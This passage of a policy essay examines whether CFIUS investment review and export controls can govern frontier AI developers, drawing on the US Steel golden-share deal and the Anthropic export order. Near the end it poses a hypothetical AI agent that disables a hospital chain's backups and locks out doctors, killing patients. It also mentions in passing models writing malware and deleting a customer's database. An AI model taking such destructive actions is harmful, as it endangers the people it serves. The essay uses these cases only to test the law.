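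The order was also broader than the rule Commerce cited for it. The rule covers military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the order restricted people from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual reason to worry about military intelligence services. That reason does not explain why a Canadian law firm needed a license.

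Commerce's other authority, the power in section 1758 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, is not limited to particular countries. But Congress said in the same section that Commerce does not have to require licenses for finished products that a company generally offers its customers. Commerce may still require them, but the wording suggests that Congress was not mainly thinking of products like Fable.

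Commerce's case was strongest for foreign employees with direct access to the weights, because giving someone the weights transfers the technology. But as Rozenshtein observes, a ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the model. For ordinary users, the objections seem stronger than the replies to them.

No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and in October it was promoting a draft bill under which Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports.

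### Where investment review still helps

The June order ended foreign access to two models within hours, and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. CFIUS has 30 days to respond to a declaration. More time would not have helped CFIUS, because the problem did not come from a foreign investment. Even if it had been reviewing a Singaporean fund's stake in Anthropic that week, it could not have used that review to cut off users in Germany.

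But this quick action also cut off Anthropic's American customers, including those using Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The government could act so quickly partly because it did not have to explain its reasons first or define which other models posed the same danger.

CFIUS is better suited to the smaller problem of investors who use their position to learn things a customer never could. A large shareholder might ask for technical briefings, send an engineer to work beside the research team, or have an observer on the board. Such contacts could bring it closer to the weights and code than any amount of prompting. If CFIUS can review the deal, it can restrict these contacts for as long as the investor holds its stake, without interrupting anyone's use of the model.

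That protection matters more now that Commerce has no general control on model weights. But removing the control also took away one of CFIUS's grounds for reviewing a small foreign stake.

CFIUS can also protect information that export law may not cover. For example, a board paper might list which employees can copy the model weights and which security fixes are months behind schedule. Even if the paper contained no controlled technology, it would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, and CFIUS could require the company to withhold it from a foreign investor's board observer.

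## Whether investment conditions can stand in for rules on AI development

When CFIUS approves a foreign investment on conditions, it can decide which computer networks an American company keeps separate, who serves as its security officer, where it stores its data and whether the investor's observer may attend a meeting. HSF Kramer points out that federal oversight of AI models has so far come mostly from existing powers and informal requests, not from a law written for AI. Without such a law, it is tempting to use CFIUS conditions to regulate AI development too, and perhaps officials could require a developer to test its models before release.

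### Six tasks and three developers

Suppose three developers build similar models. The first has only American investors. The second, a TID US business, is waiting for CFIUS to review a foreign state fund's purchase of a small stake with a board observer's seat. The third sold the same kind of stake a year ago, and CFIUS cleared the deal without conditions. The table shows what CFIUS could justify requiring of each.

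| Task | No foreign deal | Deal under review | Deal cleared without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards for model weights | Nothing | Protection of the weights against the investor | Nothing |
| Testing before release | Nothing | Checks for tampering by the investor | Nothing |
| Incident reporting | Nothing | Reports of breaches that involve the investor | Nothing |
| Limits on training | Nothing | Limits on where training happens and who takes part, but not on its scale | Nothing |
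| A pause | Nothing | A pause in the investment, but not in training | Nothing |
| A government say in corporate decisions | Nothing | A say in decisions the investor could influence | Nothing |

The first developer has made no covered transaction, and safe harbor protects the third. The third's position would change if it gave the fund new rights, took on another foreign investor with such rights, or turned out to have misled CFIUS. The outbound program would not change any entry, because it applies only to a developer's investments abroad.

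For the second developer, security is the easiest condition to justify. The developer would need access lists, separate networks and good logs to keep the fund's staff away from the weights, and these measures also slow down thieves unconnected to the fund. CFIUS could therefore impose much of a general security standard through one small deal, but it would struggle to justify the condition once the fund had sold its stake.

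Testing is harder to require through CFIUS. The committee could require checks for a backdoor put in for the investor, but a test of whether the model will write malware for any paying customer measures a danger that the investor did not create. The same distinction applies to incident reports. CFIUS already makes companies report actual or suspected violations of their agreements, and that practice would cover the observer copying a restricted file but not the model deleting a customer's database.

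One argument for limiting the size of training runs is that a leak would do more harm as models become more capable, because a foreign government would gain more by stealing their methods. But officials could address that risk more directly by further restricting the investor's access or refusing the deal.

If CFIUS suspended the deal during its review, a developer that urgently needed the fund's money for chips might have to delay a training run, but only until it found the money elsewhere.

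### The case for asking more of CFIUS

Frontier developers raise money repeatedly, often from abroad, as Anthropic has from GIC and Qatar's sovereign fund. Whenever a funding round gives a foreign investor reviewable rights, officials can negotiate again and base the new terms on what the developer's models can do by then. This would partly make up for safe harbor, which leaves earlier deals on their original terms.

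The law also gives officials wide discretion. Section 721 lists factors for them to consider, ending with any others that the President or the committee considers appropriate. Some of the conditions CFIUS used in 2025 cover business planning, including regular meetings about plans that might affect supply to the government. Agreements can last for years, and courts do not second-guess the President's judgment of the risk.

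Most of the bargaining happens long before a court could get involved. In 2025, parties withdrew 58 notices after an investigation had begun. In most cases, CFIUS had told them that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. A developer in that position might well accept a testing requirement to secure the investment.

Supporters of this approach can also point to a 2025 case in which the government used a foreign takeover of an American company to obtain vetoes over the company's factories, prices and pay.

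### How the government got a golden share in US Steel

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed in December 2023 to buy United States Steel. The companies filed with CFIUS in March 2024. The committee referred the case to President Biden in December 2024, and he prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025. President Trump had also promised to block it, but in April 2025 he ordered a new review.

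On 13 June 2025, President Trump amended Biden's ban. The White House order *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* kept the purchase prohibited unless the companies signed a national security agreement that matched the government's draft and complied with it. They signed the same day and completed the purchase on 18 June for about $14.2 billion. Under the order's wording, the prohibition could apply again if they broke the agreement.

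Nippon Steel's *[Update to Disclosed Matters] Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (2025) describes the main commitments. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion in US Steel by 2028. US citizens must hold a majority of the board seats and the top management jobs, including chief executive. Three independent directors form a security committee that supervises compliance and reports to the board and the government. According to PublicSource, the companies disclosed parts of the agreement in filings and statements, but the full text was not public.

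US Steel also issued the government a single "golden share", which pays no dividend, carries no ordinary votes and is not transferable. The share gives the government one director on a board of up to nine, and the company needs the government's written consent for decisions listed in its charter. The charter names Trump, and while he is president, he or someone he designates must give that consent. Under any other president, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. The White House said the share belonged to whoever is president, but PublicSource notes that the charter's wording is specific to Trump.

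In a November 2025 letter to the company, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the golden share. He designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. Nippon Steel had described this seat as one for an independent director, but Shapiro, though he may be independent of the company, is not independent of the government.

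Lawyers disagreed about how new this was. David Plotinsky, who used to run the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global (2025) that he knew of no other company that had issued stock to the government in this way, and no other CFIUS case that had required capital spending. He still thought the aims were close to those of ordinary agreements, which also keep operations in the United States and put government-approved directors on boards. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, called direct presidential involvement virtually unprecedented but said it might make little practical difference, since the CFIUS agencies answer to the President.

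### The first use of the veto

In September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop production there in November but planned to keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive, said he would not allow the stoppage and warned that Trump would use the golden share. US Steel reversed the plan within days. *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) relays this account from Wall Street Journal sources.

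If the account is right, a phone call was enough, and Trump never had to refuse consent formally. The veto also quickly reversed a decision that managers had already announced. Someone who wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model release could reasonably find that encouraging. But the government obtained this power on national security grounds and used it to keep a steel mill in Illinois running.

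### The same ten clauses at an AI developer

The charter lists ten things that US Steel may not do without consent, and Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the list in full. The table pairs each item with its nearest equivalent at an AI developer.

| Clause | What US Steel needs consent to do | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| a | Change its charter | Change who elects the board, or remove the veto |
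| b | Change its name, leave Pittsburgh or become a foreign company | Move its headquarters or become a foreign company |
| c | Reduce or delay promised investment | Delay a promised data center |
| d | Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant before June 2027, or other plants before June 2035 | Shut down or sell a data center |
| e | Depart from government recommendations on trade cases | Decide for itself whether to bring a trade case against a foreign rival |
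| f | Make a major acquisition of an American competitor | Buy another American AI laboratory |
| g | Sell, on average over six months, below 85% of a market price index | Undercut its rivals' prices by more than 15% |
| h | Accept direct aid from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | Accept subsidies from its investor's government |
| i | Cut base salaries before June 2030 | Cut its researchers' salaries |
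| j | Make major changes to its sourcing of raw materials and steel, unless they benefit the company | Switch chip or cloud suppliers |

Clauses b and h would suit an AI developer best, because they keep a company American and limit a foreign government's influence over it. They would also place little burden on most developers. Clause a could protect a body set up to put safety before profit, such as the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, but it would also let a president stop the company from strengthening that body.

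Clauses c and d could make a developer less cautious. If a developer had promised to build a $10 billion data center for training, and its managers then decided to stop training for a year after a worrying test result, it might need the government's consent to delay construction under clause c and to leave existing machines idle under clause d. US Steel's charter has an exception for temporary idling, which might cover a short pause but perhaps not an indefinite one, so a clause written to protect steelworkers' jobs could oblige a developer to keep training AI models.

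The price floor in clause g would be hard to apply to AI models. If the market average were $10 per million tokens, the developer could not charge less than $8.50, but AI models have no agreed price index, and their quality varies much more than that of rolled steel. High prices might slow the spread of a risky model, but they would slow the spread of a safe one too. Clause f would let officials stop two leading laboratories from merging, even if the merger would have improved the weaker one's safety practices. Clauses e, i and j are industrial policy, and it is hard to see how they would improve safety.

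None of the ten US Steel clauses concerns the safety of the company's products. To control an AI developer's releases, officials would have to add a clause, such as one barring the developer from releasing a model above a certain level of capability without consent. They could defend that clause if a foreign company were buying the whole developer, but could hardly defend it if a fund were getting only an observer's seat. The clause would also only establish who decides, without giving Under Secretary Kimmitt a standard for judging whether a model was safe or a laboratory to test it in.

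### Why US Steel is a poor guide

The main legal objection is that a danger does not arise from a foreign investment if it would also exist under wholly American ownership. According to MLex (2026), the risks in the EMCORE case were the buyer's access to know-how and the possible diversion of chips away from the United States. A foreign owner can create risks like these, but a model's ability to write malware does not depend on whether a foreign investor has an observer on the board.

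Some of US Steel's terms might not pass this test. The clause on plant closures passes, because a Japanese owner might prefer its own mills to American ones. The ban on salary cuts is much harder to connect to national security. Techdirt quotes the trade analyst Scott Lincicome, who called the security arguments "bogus" and wrote that the US military gets no steel from the company.

The two companies had the best reason to challenge the terms, but they had spent a year and a half trying to complete the deal. U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes the agreement as "on terms determined by the U.S. government", and the attached press release thanks the President for his bold leadership. The charter also includes at least one term the companies probably wanted, which bars several people linked to Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management, from acting as the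 President's designee. The case therefore shows what two companies were willing to sign when a ban was already in force, but it is little evidence of what CFIUS could impose on a company that resisted.

An AI developer would be in a much stronger position than US Steel was. Nippon Steel needed approval because it wanted to buy the whole company. A fund that wants 0.33% of a developer can give up its observer's seat and buy plain shares, and the developer can seek American investors instead.

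Investment conditions would also affect competitors unequally. *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times, argues that OpenAI's top rivals have large reserves of cash or profits and that OpenAI does not. If safety rules were conditions of foreign investment, they would apply mostly to the developers that needed it, and a rival that paid for its own data centers could release the same kind of model without testing it.

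Relying on investment conditions also risks secrecy and political use. Because CFIUS negotiates with one company at a time and may not publish what it learns, two developers could get different safety terms without outsiders knowing. An official could also give a friendly company easier terms, or use a testing condition to delay an unfriendly company's model.

### Replies to the objections

Refusing foreign money makes it harder for a developer to raise capital. The same opinion piece reports that OpenAI plans to spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030, and a company with plans on that scale can't easily turn investors away. If foreign funds were ready to supply $10 billion of a $65 billion round, a developer that refused them would have to persuade American investors to put in about 18% more than they had planned. Some developers would rather accept a testing condition, especially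 if they already run similar tests.

The secrecy of investment conditions is partly a choice. Anyone can read the list of vetoes in US Steel's charter because the company filed the charter with the securities regulator. CFIUS could publish standard terms for AI deals, in the same spirit as its risk matrix, so developers would at least know what to expect. This would leave less room for favoritism, though officials could still decide whom to excuse.

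Investment conditions cover developers unequally. One developer's agreement might show others that outside testing is affordable, and customers might come to expect it, but a competitor that saw an advantage in skipping the tests could still do so.

Investment conditions could also become less effective the more officials use them. In the Herald-Star (2025), the Mergermarket analyst Reuben Miller supported the US Steel deal but warned that golden shares might discourage foreign investment in the long run, because companies risk having the US government as a partner. Anthony Rapa, a lawyer quoted by PBS, did not expect them to deter investment and thought they would reappear only in sensitive and complex cases. For AI developers, Miller's concern seems weightier than Rapa's reassurance. If officials regularly attached safety rules to foreign deals, developers would do fewer reviewable deals,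 and officials would have fewer chances to impose conditions.

None of these replies answers the legal objection, because they show only that the government might get useful promises from developers, not that it has the power to demand them.

### What developers might accept under pressure

A developer may sign a condition that CFIUS could not lawfully impose, but the promise would be fragile. If officials later tried to fine the developer for skipping a required test, it could argue that the condition never addressed a risk from the investment. A court might have little sympathy for a company that had signed the condition, however. A new administration could also stop enforcing the condition without telling anyone.

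Officials can put pressure on AI developers even when there is no foreign investment to review. Hrishi Hari, a lawyer at Dechert, told MLex that the White House now uses "different instruments at different times to achieve its objectives", and that CFIUS is only one of them. In June 2026, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, starting with a small group of approved organizations. HSF Kramer, which collects these reports, doubts that the government's voluntary review of new models is really voluntary when officials can follow it with an export order like the one Anthropic received.

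Two voluntary arrangements cover model testing more directly than CFIUS could. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let a Commerce Department center test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The President's June order added a voluntary review of up to 30 days that focuses on hacking and other security risks. Neither arrangement lets officials block a release, but both apply to American-owned developers, who are not subject to CFIUS conditions.

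The government might also get a say in a developer's decisions by owning part of it. In July 2026, OpenAI was discussing a plan to give the government 5% of its shares, then worth nearly $43 billion, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Sam Altman wanted other American developers to contribute the same share to a public fund, which would probably need an act of Congress. Thubron (2026) reports in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that Anthropic was not part of such talks, and that critics warn the government would become both a shareholder in these companies and their regulator.

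A large stake does not necessarily bring much influence. The US government holds nearly 10% of the chip maker Intel but has no board seat, while its single share in US Steel, which pays nothing, lets it keep a factory open. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership would spread the gains from AI and which would strengthen public oversight, and the answers may well differ. Forty-three billion dollars of ordinary OpenAI shares might pay for a public dividend without giving the government the right to delay a model.

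### A serious incident at an American-owned developer

Suppose a company in Denver sells an AI agent that manages computer networks. Its founders, its employees and some American pension funds own all of it. After a routine update, the agent switches off a hospital chain's backup systems and locks doctors out of patient records for two days, and patients die. The company had released the update even though its own tests had shown similar behavior.

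A CFIUS official who wanted to act would first have to show that a foreign person had invested in the company, and none has. It is a US business and probably holds enough health data to be a TID US business, but that matters only when there is a foreign investor.

Adding a foreign shareholder helps less than one might expect:

- If a Norwegian fund owns 2% of the company with no special rights, there is still no covered transaction.
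- If CFIUS cleared a fund with an observer's seat last year, the deal has safe harbor. The deaths would not reopen it. A lie to CFIUS about the earlier test results might, if it was material to the review.
- If a foreign fund seeks an observer's seat after the incident, CFIUS can review that deal and ask what went wrong. It could treat the flaw as a vulnerability if the fund could learn how to trigger it, and require the company to repair it before the observer attends a meeting.

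The last case is the most promising, but CFIUS would impose the condition only after the deaths, and only because the company happened to need foreign money. The condition also would not apply to a competitor whose agent has the same flaw.

The outbound program fails just as early. The company is a US person, so the program covers it as an investor, but it has not invested in a foreign firm. If it also had a joint venture with an AI company in Shanghai, the Treasury could penalize it for that investment. But the penalty would be unrelated to the hospitals, and the agent could keep running in Denver.

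### What Congress would have to change

To let CFIUS deal with the Denver company, Congress would have to rewrite at least three parts of Section 721. It would need a trigger other than foreign investment, such as training or releasing a powerful model. It would have to drop the rule limiting conditions to risks that arise from the transaction. It would also have to let the President act without evidence that a foreign person might do harm, because no foreign person would be involved.

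Congress could make smaller amendments. It could let CFIUS reopen a cleared deal when the developer's models become much more capable than they were at the time of the review. It could write its own definition of sensitive AI models for CFIUS, so that the committee would not depend on whether Commerce keeps model weights on an export list. Or it could make any foreign state's purchase of more than $1 billion of a frontier developer's shares reviewable, whatever rights came with them. The $3 billion purchase of plain shares in the earlier example would then be a covered transaction. Under all three changes, officials would still be reviewing what a foreign investor might learn or do. The changes would improve the protection of model weights but do almost nothing for model testing.

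A bolder amendment would keep the foreign trigger but let the government impose conditions to address any hazard. A developer with a reviewable foreign investor would then have to test its models to the government's satisfaction. The rule's coverage would depend on an arbitrary threshold for foreign ownership. If any foreign shareholder were enough, the law would cover every developer whose shares trade on a stock exchange, since foreigners can buy them. If the threshold were 10%, developers would keep their foreign investors at 9.9%. The law would not cover the Denver company, the one whose model killed people, in either case.

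If Congress also removed the foreign trigger, it would be putting an AI licensing law in an odd place, a statute designed to review foreign investment. CFIUS works in private because it handles intelligence about particular buyers, and it negotiates terms case by case because buyers differ. AI developers need to know a testing standard before they train a model, and the standard should be the same for all of them. They would also need a way to appeal when officials rejected a model, but Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the President's findings. A separate statute could set public tests, name an agency with the staff to run them, and apply to the Denver company as soon as it finished its update.
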